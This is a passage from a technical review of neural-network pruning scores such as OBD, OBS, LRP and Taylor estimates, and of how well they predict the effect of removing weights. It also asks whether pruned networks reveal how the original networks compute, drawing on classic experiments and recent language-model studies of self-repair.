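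Input B still shifts the hidden unit's input on every example, because its weight is 1.23. But A's weight is larger than the other three combined (3.15 against 2.07), so with these average weights, and leaving aside any constant term, B, C and D together can never override A. The relevance score correctly identifies A as the input that decides the answer, though the weights also show that B has an influence. Whether the network "computes with" B depends on whether the phrase means that B has an influence or that it decides the answer.

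### A rule, an exception and two losses

The second task had a rule, that the output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, and one exception, that it should also be on when all four inputs are off. With two hidden units, training produced one unit that responded to the rule and one that responded to the exception. By Mozer and Smolensky's count, the rule unit accounts for fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs and the exception unit for one. Over 100 trained networks, the rule unit's average relevance was 1.49 and the exception unit's was 0.17, with standard errors of 0.005 or less. Removing the exception unit would leave a network that one short rule could describe, but it would give the wrong output for one of the sixteen inputs.

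This is probably the most persuasive example in the early literature. The score separated the general rule from the special case, and the experimenters could check the result because they had written the task. But the exception unit is as much a part of how the network works as the rule unit. It scores low because its case comes up only once in sixteen examples. If the all-off input made up half the training data, the unit's relevance would presumably be far higher, although it would do the same job.

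The ranking also depended on the loss. Mozer and Smolensky got these scores from the absolute error. Squared error reversed the order, giving the rule unit 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033. The network always learned the exception last, so when training stopped, its output for that input was further from the target than its outputs for the others. The slope of the squared error is twice the remaining error. If the remaining error were 0.01 on each of the fifteen ordinary inputs and 0.2 on the exception, the slopes would add up to 0.3 for the fifteen and 0.4 for the exception alone.

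If we deleted each unit and measured the squared error directly, the rule unit should still rank first, because it determines the output in far more cases. The reversed ranking is therefore an error in the gradient estimate. An engineer who has only the estimate would prune the rule unit and keep the exception unit.

Something similar happens in current language models. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Scores based on each part's effect on the final answer token, the obvious measure, saturated in every such model. Pruning by these scores made reasoning accuracy collapse but barely changed perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

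### The trains

In the train problem, a network had to tell "east" trains from "west" trains using seven features, such as whether a car was long or had white wheels. Two rules each solve it with only two features. One rule is that east trains have a long car and a triangular load in a car. The other is that they have an open car or white wheels.

A trained network used nearly all seven of its inputs, because six of them were partly correlated with the answer. Mozer and Smolensky then pruned the inputs from seven to two. In each of 100 runs, the remaining inputs were one of the only two pairs sufficient to determine the answer. Seven inputs form 21 possible pairs, so random pruning would succeed 9.5% of the time. Other pruning procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

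The result shows that the scores can lead to a minimal description of the task, but not that the original network used that description. The procedure retrains the network after each removal, so the final network had learned to do with two inputs what the first one did with nearly all of them. Either pair is enough to solve the problem, so ending with one of them is also weak evidence that the first network relied on that pair more than the other.

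Mozer and Smolensky had some evidence that trimming uncovers existing structure. Removing a hidden unit often left performance within the required margin before any retraining, which they took as a sign that the solution was not spread over all the hidden units. They also trained networks to copy one of four input bits, with two other bits selecting which one. Networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn this in 17% of runs, but networks trimmed from eight hidden units to four never failed. Mozer and Smolensky wrote that there generally seemed to be an easy path from a solution with many units to one with fewer.

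### A chart of 10,000 scores

Le Cun and colleagues worked on reading handwritten digits, a practical problem with no known rule to check their scores against. They presented Optimal Brain Damage mostly as an automatic way to shrink a network, but they also used it as a design tool. They charted the scores of all 10,000 adjustable weights in the digit network they had published the year before, and were surprised to find that several large groups of weights were expendable.

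Using the charts, they removed the whole second-to-last layer, which halved the number of weights. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training examples and by 50% on the test examples, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. They concluded that squared error was not the best objective for this task. Further changes of this kind reduced the network to about a quarter of its original weights, and automatic deletion then removed more than half of those.

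Pruning scores can be used for more than choosing which weights to delete. The chart showed something about the network's architecture that its designers had not known. Whether the network relied on the missing layer depends on the measure, because without it the training error rose but the network classified new digits better. The layer may have mainly helped the network fit its training examples closely, which would explain the much larger rise in training error. The chart can't settle this, because a low score for a group of weights doesn't show what those weights were doing.

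Le Cun and colleagues also argued that a network with a short description is more likely to do well on new data, because it has presumably "extracted the essence of the data" and dropped the redundancy. On this view, the parts that survive pruning are the essential ones, so small networks are worth examining.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tests a version of this idea in language models. It compares models before and after pruning by magnitude or by Wanda, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into many separate features. Pruning tended to destroy generic, frequently active features and preserve specialised ones. But the surviving features had no more effect on the models' outputs than those that didn't survive.

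### Networks small enough to read

Hassibi and Stork listed rule extraction among the purposes of Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS). They began with a nine-weight network trained on XOR, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) and OBS each chose a different weight to delete. After OBS deleted its weight and adjusted the others, the network still solved the task perfectly. After either of the other deletions, retraining could not bring the error back to zero. In networks trained from other starting points, magnitude pruning and OBD sometimes chose a correct weight, but only OBS did so every time.

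Hassibi and Stork then turned to the MONK's problems, three benchmark tasks from a machine learning competition. They took the competition's best networks, which the competitors had trained with weight decay, and pruned them without retraining. The pruning did not change the networks' accuracy.

| Problem | Weights before | Weights after OBS | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
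| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 93.4% | 97.2% |

Hassibi and Stork pruned networks trained on data generated from logical rules, and claimed that the pruned networks were simple enough for someone to recover those rules. They suggested that this might answer the common complaint that neural networks are unintelligible. They named an existing method that could extract the rules, but they didn't show an extraction.

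The claim is plausible for a network with four weights, whose behaviour one could work out by hand. But the third network gets 2.8% of the test cases wrong, so a rule that described it exactly could not be quite the rule that generated the data. The rules would also describe the pruned network rather than the original. OBS adjusts the remaining weights after every deletion, so the final 14 weights no longer have the values they had in the original 58-weight network. On the first two problems both networks answer every test case correctly, but they may not reach those answers in the same way.

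Hassibi and Stork also pruned a network for NETtalk, the task of pronouncing English text. They cut it from 5,546 weights to 1,560, with some retraining, and its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. No short set of rules had generated this data, and they did not claim that anyone could read rules off the pruned network.

A network with fewer weights is not necessarily easier to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) prunes a vision transformer, an image network built from attention heads. Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning that neurons formed groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. But the circuits for different image classes overlapped at least as much as before. Each circuit contained far fewer weights only because the whole network did, and it made up at least as large a share of the network as before. A four-weight network is easy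 to understand because it is tiny, but a large network pruned to 30% of its weights is still far larger than that.

### An explanation method as a pruning score

The earlier researchers started from a pruning score and hoped to learn something about the network. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) instead used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for making attribution maps, to decide what to prune.

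Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from a network's output. Yeom and colleagues gave the correct class a relevance of 1. The method divides this among the units in the previous layer in proportion to their positive contributions to the class's score, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on down to the input, keeping the total the same in every layer. The relevance at the input forms an attribution map. To prune, Yeom and colleagues used the relevance of the hidden units instead, adding it up in each channel and removing the channels with the least.

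LRP measures how much a unit contributes to the prediction, which can differ from the effect of removing it. In the ice-cream kiosk network, the single warmth unit supplies the whole prediction, so its relevance is 1. If we split it into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, each copy's relevance is 0.5, while its OBD score is a quarter of the original unit's. The difference is greater in the version that caps sales at 40 and gives each copy the full outgoing weight. Deleting either copy changes nothing on a 25-degree day, but LRP would still give each a relevance of 0.5, because each supplies half of the sum before the cap. That looks like the better answer for someone who wants to know which units the network uses to compute its prediction.

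Because this version of LRP counts only positive contributions to the correct class, it gives no relevance to a unit whose only effect is to lower the score of a wrong class, although deleting that unit could change the answer. LRP scores can also differ between two networks that compute the same function but have different layers, so Yeom and colleagues had to merge some layers of their ResNets before scoring them.

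They first tested the method on networks that sorted points in a plane into two or four classes. Each network had three layers of 1,000 neurons, and they deleted the 1,000 neurons with the lowest scores without retraining. On the four-class task, the full network classified 95.0% of the training points correctly. When they used five sample points per class to compute the scores, accuracy after pruning was 91.9% with LRP, 91.0% with magnitude and 77.3% with first-order Taylor scores.

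LRP and magnitude kept the network's behaviour about equally well but chose mostly different neurons, although Yeom and colleagues had expected them to choose much the same ones. Among the 250 neurons that each method ranked lowest, the overlap was between 0.2% and 9.8%, depending on the task. Among the 250 that each ranked highest, it was 8.3%, 8.6% and 23.2% on the three tasks. Two random sets of 250 neurons out of 3,000 would share 8.3% on average, so on two of the tasks the overlap among the top-ranked neurons was about what chance would predict. Yeom and colleagues called the results "valid, yet completely different pruning solutions".

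A network with 3,000 neurons has far more capacity than it needs to separate points in a plane, and many different subsets of its neurons can keep its behaviour nearly intact. Good accuracy after pruning therefore shows that the surviving neurons are enough, but not that they are the ones the full network computes with. This is a serious problem for the argument that a ranking shows how a network works. The toy task had a known boundary between the classes, but nobody knew which neurons ought to rank highest.

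The rankings also varied with the data used to compute them. When Yeom and colleagues computed the scores from different samples of ten points per class, about 93% of LRP's top 250 neurons stayed the same, but only about half of the Taylor score's did. The full ranking was much less stable, with a rank correlation between samples of about 0.15 for LRP and 0.08 for Taylor. They attributed LRP's low correlation to minor local changes in the order. A correlation of 0.15 seems too low for that, and suggests only the two ends of the ranking carry much information.

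In large image networks, LRP's advantage was clearest without fine-tuning. Yeom and colleagues pruned networks to recognise three ImageNet classes, computing the scores from ten images of each class. At some pruning levels, LRP's accuracy was higher than the Taylor score's by 9.6 percentage points in VGG-16, 61.8 in ResNet-18 and 51.8 in ResNet-50. With fine-tuning, the gaps were much smaller. For example, after pruning 55% of VGG-16's filters for scene recognition, LRP reached 84.0% and Taylor 83.0%. The rankings also implied that the spare capacity was in different places. In VGG-16, LRP and magnitude mostly removed filters near the output, while the Taylor and gradient scores removed more filters near the input.

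### The argument since 2025

The general claim that pruning can show how a network works now also appears in papers that use pruning for other purposes. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025), which removes neurons to undo the effects of noisy training data, states that selective removal "can reveal the internal organization of neural networks" and show how different components contribute to a task. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group as *Pruning by Explaining*, extends LRP to language models and uses it both to compress them and to find circuits.

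*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks each attention head and measures the expected rise in the loss on a task, which is almost exactly what Mozer and Smolensky called relevance. The paper then converts the head scores into scores for individual weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also recommends such interventions as a guide to pruning, but notes that testing every component takes a lot of computation and that faster gradient estimates are less accurate.

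A language model may not have units with roles as distinct as those of the rule unit and the exception unit. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* finds that importance can't be localized to groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancel out. The paper's experiments also failed to separate importance for reasoning from importance in general.

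*Causal Mechanism Reduction* gives the most careful recent version of the argument. It treats pruning and interpretability as the same problem of finding which internal parts one can replace without changing what the network does. Pruning engineers check the answer by measuring accuracy, while interpretability researchers also check whether the smaller network responds like the original when its activations are altered. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another.

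The paper links the two checks with a bound. Suppose that, under these interventions, the original network's score for its chosen class always beats the runner-up by at least γ. Replacing some units with constants can change the answer only if at least one class's score moves by γ/2 or more. Let D be the average squared change in the class scores, added up over the classes. By a standard inequality, such a large move can happen in at most a fraction D/(γ/2)² of cases, so the two networks agree in at least

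1 − 4D/γ²

of them. If γ is 4 and D is 0.2, they agree at least 95% of the time. The paper's pruning score, the variance score that rescaling leaves unchanged, estimates how much each unit adds to D.

In the train problem, the trimmed network had retrained, so its two remaining inputs might have taken over work that other inputs did before. Here the surviving units keep their weights, and the bound covers interventions on those units, so a small D is evidence that they do the same work in both networks. The bound applies only when the original network favors its answer by a clear margin, so it gives no guarantee for inputs where two classes are nearly tied. In experiments on image classifiers, pruning by this score consistently kept the probabilities under intervention closer to the original's, but it only slightly increased how often the two networks chose the same class.

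## How well do the scores predict what removing weights does?

A pruning score predicts how much the loss will change when a part of the network is removed. Researchers can check the prediction by deleting the part, running the network again without retraining it, and measuring the change. The argument that a ranking shows how a network works assumes that these predictions are accurate. The better scores are accurate for removing one part at a time but much worse for removing many at once. A ranking based on exact measurements of each part's removal also does much worse when many parts are removed together.

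### One channel at a time

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish 200 bird species, then deleted each of its 4,224 channels in turn, recording the change in training loss before restoring the channel. Many deletions had almost no effect, a few raised the loss considerably, and some lowered it slightly. Channels near the input tended to matter more than those near the output, but every layer had some channels that ranked high in importance and some that ranked low.

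They compared this measured ranking with the ranking from each score by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For N channels, with d the difference between a channel's places in the two rankings, the formula is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (N(N² − 1))

The table gives their results for the bird network and, in the last column, for AlexNet on ImageNet. "Rescaled" marks the scores they adjusted to be comparable between layers.

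| Score | Birds, within each layer | Birds, whole network | Birds, whole network, rescaled | ImageNet, within each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Average activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| OBD | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| First-order Taylor | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

On the bird network, the first-order Taylor score did best, with a correlation of 0.73 between its ranking and the ranking by actual effect of removal. The two rankings still differed by a typical (root-mean-square) distance of about 900 places out of 4,224, compared with about 1,700 for a random order. The Taylor score's correlation was highest in the first layer, at 0.95, and lowest in the eighth, at 0.54.

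Without rescaling, the Taylor score was almost useless for comparing channels in different layers, though OBD worked without it. Rescaling gives every layer's scores the same overall size. This relies on an assumption about how importance is spread over the layers, which happened to suit this network.

The lead over magnitude did not hold in every test. On ImageNet, magnitude, OBD and Taylor did about equally well within layers. Across all of AlexNet, OBD reached 0.72, the plain magnitude score 0.67 and the rescaled Taylor score 0.55.

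The measured effect of removing a channel may also depend on whether the loss is computed on training images or new ones. The bird network got 72.2% of new images right, but its training loss was only 0.0046, so it had fitted its roughly 6,000 training images almost perfectly. A channel could matter for fitting those images without helping much on new ones. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues measured removal effects in networks trained for ImageNet, once on training images and once on test images, and the two sets of measurements had a 95.67% correlation. When they recomputed their comparison of scores from the test images, the entries changed by 0.04 on average and the order of the methods stayed the same. ImageNet has over a million training images, so this is weaker evidence about a network fitted to a few thousand.

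### Where the gate goes

The 2019 study covered newer networks. Many of these use batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's average and spread, then applies a scale and shift learned in training. Molchanov and colleagues took the squared change in loss as the measured effect and tried computing the Taylor score at several places. The table shows rank correlations across all layers. ResNet-18 classifies small photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and the other three networks classify ImageNet pictures. Computing curvatures for the ImageNet networks would have taken too much memory.

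| Score | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.861 | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |
| OBD | 0.901 | – | – | – |
| First-order Taylor, summed over a channel's weights | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.983 | 0.817 |
| First-order Taylor, gate after normalisation | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| Second-order Taylor, gate after normalisation | 0.957 | – | – | – |
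| Their first-order score of 2016 | – | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |

In ResNet-101, a correlation of 0.965 means that a deletion's predicted rank is typically off by about 8% of the list's length, compared with 26% when ranking by magnitude. Gradients already computed during training can therefore predict quite closely how thousands of separate deletions rank by their effect.

Part of this agreement comes from differences between layers. If the channels of one layer all matter more than those of another, a score can have a high correlation by ranking the layers correctly. In ResNet-101, the best score's average correlation is 0.965 across layers and 0.870 within them. In DenseNet-201, magnitude's correlation is higher within layers (0.737) than across them (0.300), as expected from the rescaling argument, because weight sizes are not comparable between layers.

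The position of the gate can strongly affect how well the score predicts the effect of removing a channel. In ResNet-18, placing the gates before the normalisation step lowered the correlation for the first convolution in each block from 0.955 to 0.275. A likely reason is that normalisation undoes small changes of scale. If the gate shrinks a channel by 1%, normalisation scales it back up and the loss stays the same, so the slope is close to zero even though closing the gate completely would still remove the channel.

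### Many weights at once

Pruning deletes thousands of weights, and the effect of deleting them together may differ from the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. In their original paper, Le Cun and colleagues added up the OBD scores of the weights they had deleted from their digit network and compared the total with the actual rise in error. The two agreed well for about the first 800 of the network's 2,578 weights. After that, the error rose faster than predicted.

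They gave two reasons. First, OBD drops the cross terms, which become disproportionately important as more weights are deleted. Ten deleted weights have 10 terms of their own and 45 cross terms, while 800 have 800 and 319,600. Second, the later deletions involve larger weights, for which the terms beyond the curvature matter. Doubling the size of a deleted weight multiplies its curvature term by four, but the next term in the series by eight.

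The OBD scores still ranked weights usefully where their totals mispredicted the increase in error. Deleting weights in order of their OBD scores raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude, and deleting them at random raised it too much to plot on the same chart.

Even an exact score for each weight can fail to predict the effect of removing several weights together. In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) trained a small digit-recognition network and calculated, every 50 steps, how the loss would change if a fraction of the 200 weights in its first layer were removed. One of the scores was the exact change in loss from deleting each weight by itself. Throughout training, about 35% of the weights had negative scores, meaning that deleting any one of them would have lowered the loss. Deleting the two lowest-scoring weights together also lowered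 it. Deleting the ten lowest-scoring weights lowered the loss early in training, but after about 1,000 steps it raised the loss, in some cases by more than deleting ten weights at random.

The effects of deleting units one at a time may not add up to the effect of deleting them together. Suppose a network predicts that a kiosk will make 46 sales on a day when it makes 40, and three of the network's units each add 6 to the prediction. The squared-error loss is 36, and deleting any one of the three units reduces it to zero. The three separate effects add up to a fall of 108, but deleting all three units lowers the prediction to 28 and raises the loss by 108, to 144. Deleting one unit already corrects the error, so deleting the other two makes the prediction too low.

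In Evci's tests, ranking the weights by the absolute size of their effect worked much better. This ranking would keep the three kiosk units, each with an effect of 36, and first remove parts whose removal changes little in either direction. Molchanov and colleagues had already found the same on the bird network. When they deleted channels in order of the measured effects, without retraining or measuring again, accuracy fell less with absolute changes than with signed ones. The sign also explains why, in a 2019 test on ResNet-18, OBD had a rank correlation of 0.901 with the measured effects but pruned the network badly. Molchanov and colleagues had squared the OBD scores to compute the correlation but pruned with the signed scores, and some of the estimated curvatures were negative.

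When Evci deleted 160 of the 200 weights at once, magnitude did best. The absolute Taylor and curvature scores occasionally produced a smaller loss, but at other points in training their loss jumped, while magnitude's stayed steady. The test covered only one layer of a small network on an easy task. Evci's score combining gradient and curvature also omits the factor of ½ from the Taylor series, which may have hurt its results.

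### Why a local estimate fails over a long step

Interactions between weights only partly explain the prediction errors. A Taylor series approximates the loss near the current weights, but deleting a weight sets it to zero, which may be far from its current value.

Suppose the kiosk network that caps its prediction at 40 has a single warmth unit with an outgoing weight of 4. On a 30-degree day the unit's activation is 15, so it contributes 60, which the cap reduces to 40, the right answer. A small change to the weight doesn't change the prediction, so the gradient, the curvature and every Taylor score are zero. The prediction stays at 40 until the weight shrinks to about 2.7, then falls as the weight shrinks further. When the weight reaches zero, the loss is 1,600.

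Deleting weights moves the network a distance equal to the square root of the sum of their squares, so deleting 100 weights of size 1 moves it ten times as far as deleting one of them. Magnitude pruning uses no information about the loss, but for any given number of deletions it moves the network the shortest possible distance. This helps to explain why magnitude holds up. By contrast, a Taylor score can select a large weight for deletion because the loss is flat around the weight's current value.

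Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, tried two ways of making each pruning step change the weights less. They pruned in up to 140 rounds, recomputing the scores each round without retraining. They also added a penalty to each score in proportion to the squared weight. A large enough penalty turns any score into the magnitude score. They removed 98.85% of the weights of a small digit-recognition network and 95.6% of the weights of two image networks trained on CIFAR-10.

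The number of rounds made a large difference. When OBD pruned in a single round without the penalty, all five runs diverged. The next table shows the rise in error rate immediately after pruning, in percentage points, with the best settings for each score.

| Network | Magnitude | OBD | First-order Taylor | Gradient and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 72.1 | 64.9 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
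| VGG11 | 56.2 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 74.1 | 49.1 | 26.8 | 21.5 |

The Taylor scores did worse than magnitude when pruning took one long step, but clearly better when it took many short ones. OBD did worse than the other two because it assumes a zero gradient, which is no longer true once the first round has moved the network away from its minimum. The comparison slightly favours the other scores because magnitude has no settings to tune, but probably not by 50 points.

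Recomputing scores during pruning helps even when the scores are exact. Molchanov and colleagues removed 100 channels at a time from ResNet-18 without fine-tuning. Rankings computed once did clearly worse than rankings updated after each removal, including when the rankings used measured removal effects. On a smaller network, they tested every possible combination of channels to delete from the first layer. For small numbers of deletions, the best combination was not significantly better than repeatedly measuring each channel's effect and deleting the least harmful one.

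This makes it hard to read the ranking as a description of the network. Scores computed once describe the intact network, but only one part at a time, and the network cannot safely lose the whole bottom half of the list together. Scores recomputed after each round of pruning predict the damage better, but they describe a network that has already lost many of its parts. By the last of 140 rounds, the network has only a few percent of its original weights, and it may depend on a weight that hardly mattered in the original.

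### Parts that cover for each other

All these comparisons judge a score against the measured effect of a deletion, but that effect can understate how much a network relies on a part. In the capped kiosk network described earlier, deleting either of the two warmth units changes nothing while the other remains. If such redundancy is common, a score that predicts single removals perfectly will rank many working parts near the bottom.

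In *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, Segee and Carter (1991) trained small networks to compute the sine of a number. They then trained copies with the same starting weights, deleting the unit with the lowest relevance score after every 500 passes through the data. In one typical pair, the ordinary network had 180 weights and the pruned one had 62. Segee and Carter set each weight to zero in turn and measured the rise in error.

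They had expected the larger network, which had 118 more weights, to tolerate the loss of a weight better, but the two were equally fragile. In both, deleting certain single weights raised the root-mean-square error by at least 0.707, which is the error of a network that always answers zero.

Segee and Carter also found that the weights left in the pruned network corresponded almost one to one with the significant weights of the unpruned one. This supports the view that the ranking shows what the network relies on, because pruning during training left the same structure that training without pruning produced. They suggested that the starting weights already determine which units will matter. The relevance scores were less informative about individual weights. Even the most relevant units had some weights whose deletion did almost nothing, and the sizes of a unit's weights predicted its relevance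 about as well as the score did.

In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input, so removing one part can change what later layers do. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences that should end with one of two names mentioned earlier. Three attention heads, called Name Mover Heads, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed all three, heads in later layers changed their outputs and made up for some of the loss.

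Other heads compensated for the loss of the Name Movers in two ways. Two "negative heads" normally lower the score of the name that the Name Movers promote. Without the Name Movers, they attend to the name less and lower its score less, which accounted for 39% of the repair. Backup heads attend to the name more when the Name Movers are gone, and raise its score themselves.

The two mechanisms affect pruning scores differently. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the right answer, and a later head always takes away a third of what the first one added. Deleting the first head then lowers the right answer's total by only 2 points. A gradient-based score would also give 2, because a small change in the first head's output changes the later head's response in proportion. But if a backup switches on only when the first head is nearly gone, the gradient at the intact network does not reflect it. The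 score will then be higher than the measured effect of deletion, though it is arguably a better account than that measurement of what the network normally uses.

This self-repair also occurs in other tasks and models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from language models that were completing factual statements. They found that another layer compensated, and that some late layers routinely lower the score of the most likely next word. These effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would be an obvious reason for a network to develop backups.

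*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines how language models compensate for the removal of single attention heads. It describes this repair as imperfect and noisy, and attributes it to more than one mechanism. Because the repair varies so much, multiplying a measured removal effect by a fixed factor won't correct for it.

Layers also compensate for each other when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two contributions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of open language models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally large, the second layer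 cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way, nor did neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. The pattern was absent at the start of training and grew stronger over time.

Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on the models and found that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the preceding layer's contribution. Deleting part of one layer therefore probably also removes some of the next layer's correction, so the measured effect is smaller than the part's full contribution. Whether this understates how much the network relies on the part depends on what the correction does. If it only discards material the model doesn't need, the smaller figure may be the better measure.

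Deleting parts in combination could help, but testing every pair of the bird network's 4,224 channels would take about 8.9 million runs through the data, and it would still miss any function shared by three channels.

### Immediate and lasting damage

Measuring the effect of a removal also doesn't show whether retraining could repair the damage. In the XOR network, retraining could not repair the deletions that magnitude pruning and OBD chose, and Hassibi and Stork concluded that both methods had picked the wrong weight. Magnitude pruning had chosen a weight leading into the output unit, while OBD had chosen one leading into the same hidden unit as the correct weight. Hassibi and Stork attributed OBD's mistake to the diagonal approximation.

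The XOR test is a hard one for OBD, though. An OBD score estimates how much the loss rises when one weight is deleted and the other eight are held fixed, while the test checks whether those eight could solve the task at any setting that retraining can reach. Deleting a weight may barely raise the loss even if retraining can't make up for its absence. Weight a in the four-weight example was the opposite case, since deleting it raised the loss a lot but retraining easily made up for it. The test is also hard because a network with nine weights has very little spare capacity.

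In larger networks, the immediate damage from pruning was a poor guide to accuracy after fine-tuning. Laurent and colleagues fine-tuned all their pruned networks and asked whether those with the smallest change in loss after pruning ended up the most accurate. The rank correlation was 0.67 for the digit network but only 0.27 and 0.20 for the two image networks, and a search over other fine-tuning settings gave similar results. In those two, one pass through the training data erased the difference in loss between magnitude pruning and the best Taylor score. Before fine-tuning, the VGG11 network pruned by magnitude was 50 percentage points behind the one pruned by the first-order score. After full fine-tuning, it was half a point behind.

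## Does it matter which weights are kept if the network is retrained?

Engineers usually judge a pruning score by how accurate the network is after pruning and retraining. If a worse choice of weights would have given the same accuracy, high accuracy is not evidence that the score kept the weights the network relied on. Suppose an engineer keeps the top-ranked half of a network's weights and retrains it, and the network then classifies 92% of test images correctly. If keeping a random half and retraining also gives 92%, the accuracy is no evidence that the ranking chose better weights than chance would.

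Researchers have tried several controls, and each discards different information. Keeping a random set of weights ignores the ranking by score. Shuffling the mask within each layer keeps the same number of weights in that layer but changes which ones. Reinitialising keeps the mask but gives the surviving weights new random values before training, which tests whether their old values mattered.

### Random channels

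Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, removed channels from a VGG-16 that got 69% of ImageNet test images right. They started at the last convolutional layer and worked back towards the input, removing the same fraction of channels from each layer and fine-tuning briefly after each layer. Then they fine-tuned the whole pruned network for 12 passes through a tenth of the training data. They compared choosing channels at random with choosing them by each of six scores. The table gives the final accuracy, in per cent, for five of them.

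| Channels chosen by | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65.0 | 56.9 | 41.5 |
| Weight magnitude | 66.7 | 59.3 | 43.6 |
| Average activation | 65.2 | 57.0 | 40.9 |
| Share of zero activations | 64.7 | 56.4 | 42.2 |
| Entropy of activations | 64.1 | 54.9 | 40.5 |
| Size of the gradient | 63.6 | 54.3 | 37.9 |

Magnitude beat random choice by about two points, and the other scores did about as well as random choice or worse. When Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned the half-pruned networks on all the training data, magnitude's lead shrank to 0.6 points. On ResNet-50 they tested only magnitude against random choice, and random choice won all six comparisons by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

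They also pruned VGG-16 for a task with only 52 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. One of the scores was the average gradient size over images of those classes, which should favour the channels that matter for those classes. After fine-tuning with half the channels removed, networks pruned by this score reached 79.5%, and randomly pruned ones reached 82.0%.

Retraining can't explain all of this. Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy after pruning each layer, before fine-tuning, and found that pruning at random did no more damage than pruning by score, except in the four layers nearest the input, where pruning by magnitude did less. So most of these scores were poor guides even to the immediate effect of removal. This fits the AlexNet measurements, in which average activation was almost useless for predicting the effects of removal within a layer. Mittal and colleagues didn't test Optimal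 Brain Damage (OBD) or the first-order Taylor score, which might have beaten random choice by more, at least before fine-tuning.

### The same architecture with new weights

Mittal and colleagues kept the trained weights of the surviving channels. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) discarded those weights too. They took the architectures that published pruning methods had produced, started each one from new random weights, and trained it using no more computation than the large network's training had used.

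In several of these methods, the engineer chooses in advance how many channels each layer will keep, and the score determines only which ones. Training the pruned architecture from scratch therefore uses no information from the score. When ResNet-34 was pruned by magnitude at two levels, the fine-tuned networks reached 72.6% and 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet, while the same architectures trained from scratch reached 73.0% and 72.9%.

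Other methods rank channels across the whole network, so the ranking also sets the width of each layer. One of these, Network Slimming, ranks channels by the scales that batch normalisation learns. Here too, training the pruned network from scratch beat fine-tuning it in eight of ten comparisons. VGG networks with the widths it chose matched the accuracy of uniformly pruned ones with a fifth as many weights. In ResNets and DenseNets, the method removed nearly the same share of channels from every layer, and its architectures were often no better than uniformly pruned ones.

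For individual weights, the trained values mattered more. Liu and colleagues removed 60% of the convolutional weights of a ResNet-50 by magnitude. Fine-tuning the remaining weights restored the full network's ImageNet accuracy of 76.1%, while training the same pruned network from scratch reached 74.9%. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, training from scratch did about as well as fine-tuning until about 80% of the weights were removed. At 95%, it was worse on two of the three networks, by 0.8 points each. Both methods kept the same weights, so the comparison shows that the trained values were useful, but not whether keeping a different set of weights would have worked as well.

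### Scores computed before training

SNIP computes its first-order score before the network is trained. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested it along with three other scores computed at that point: magnitude; SynFlow, which needs no data and scores a weight by the paths running through it; and GraSP, which is designed to keep the weights that help gradients flow during training.

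"Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization: Why Are We Missing the Mark?" tested four scores computed before training: SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and weight magnitude. It randomly shuffled which weights were removed within each layer, then trained the network. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for all four scores. Giving the remaining weights new starting values did not lower accuracy either. The only useful information the scores provided was the fraction of weights to remove from each layer.

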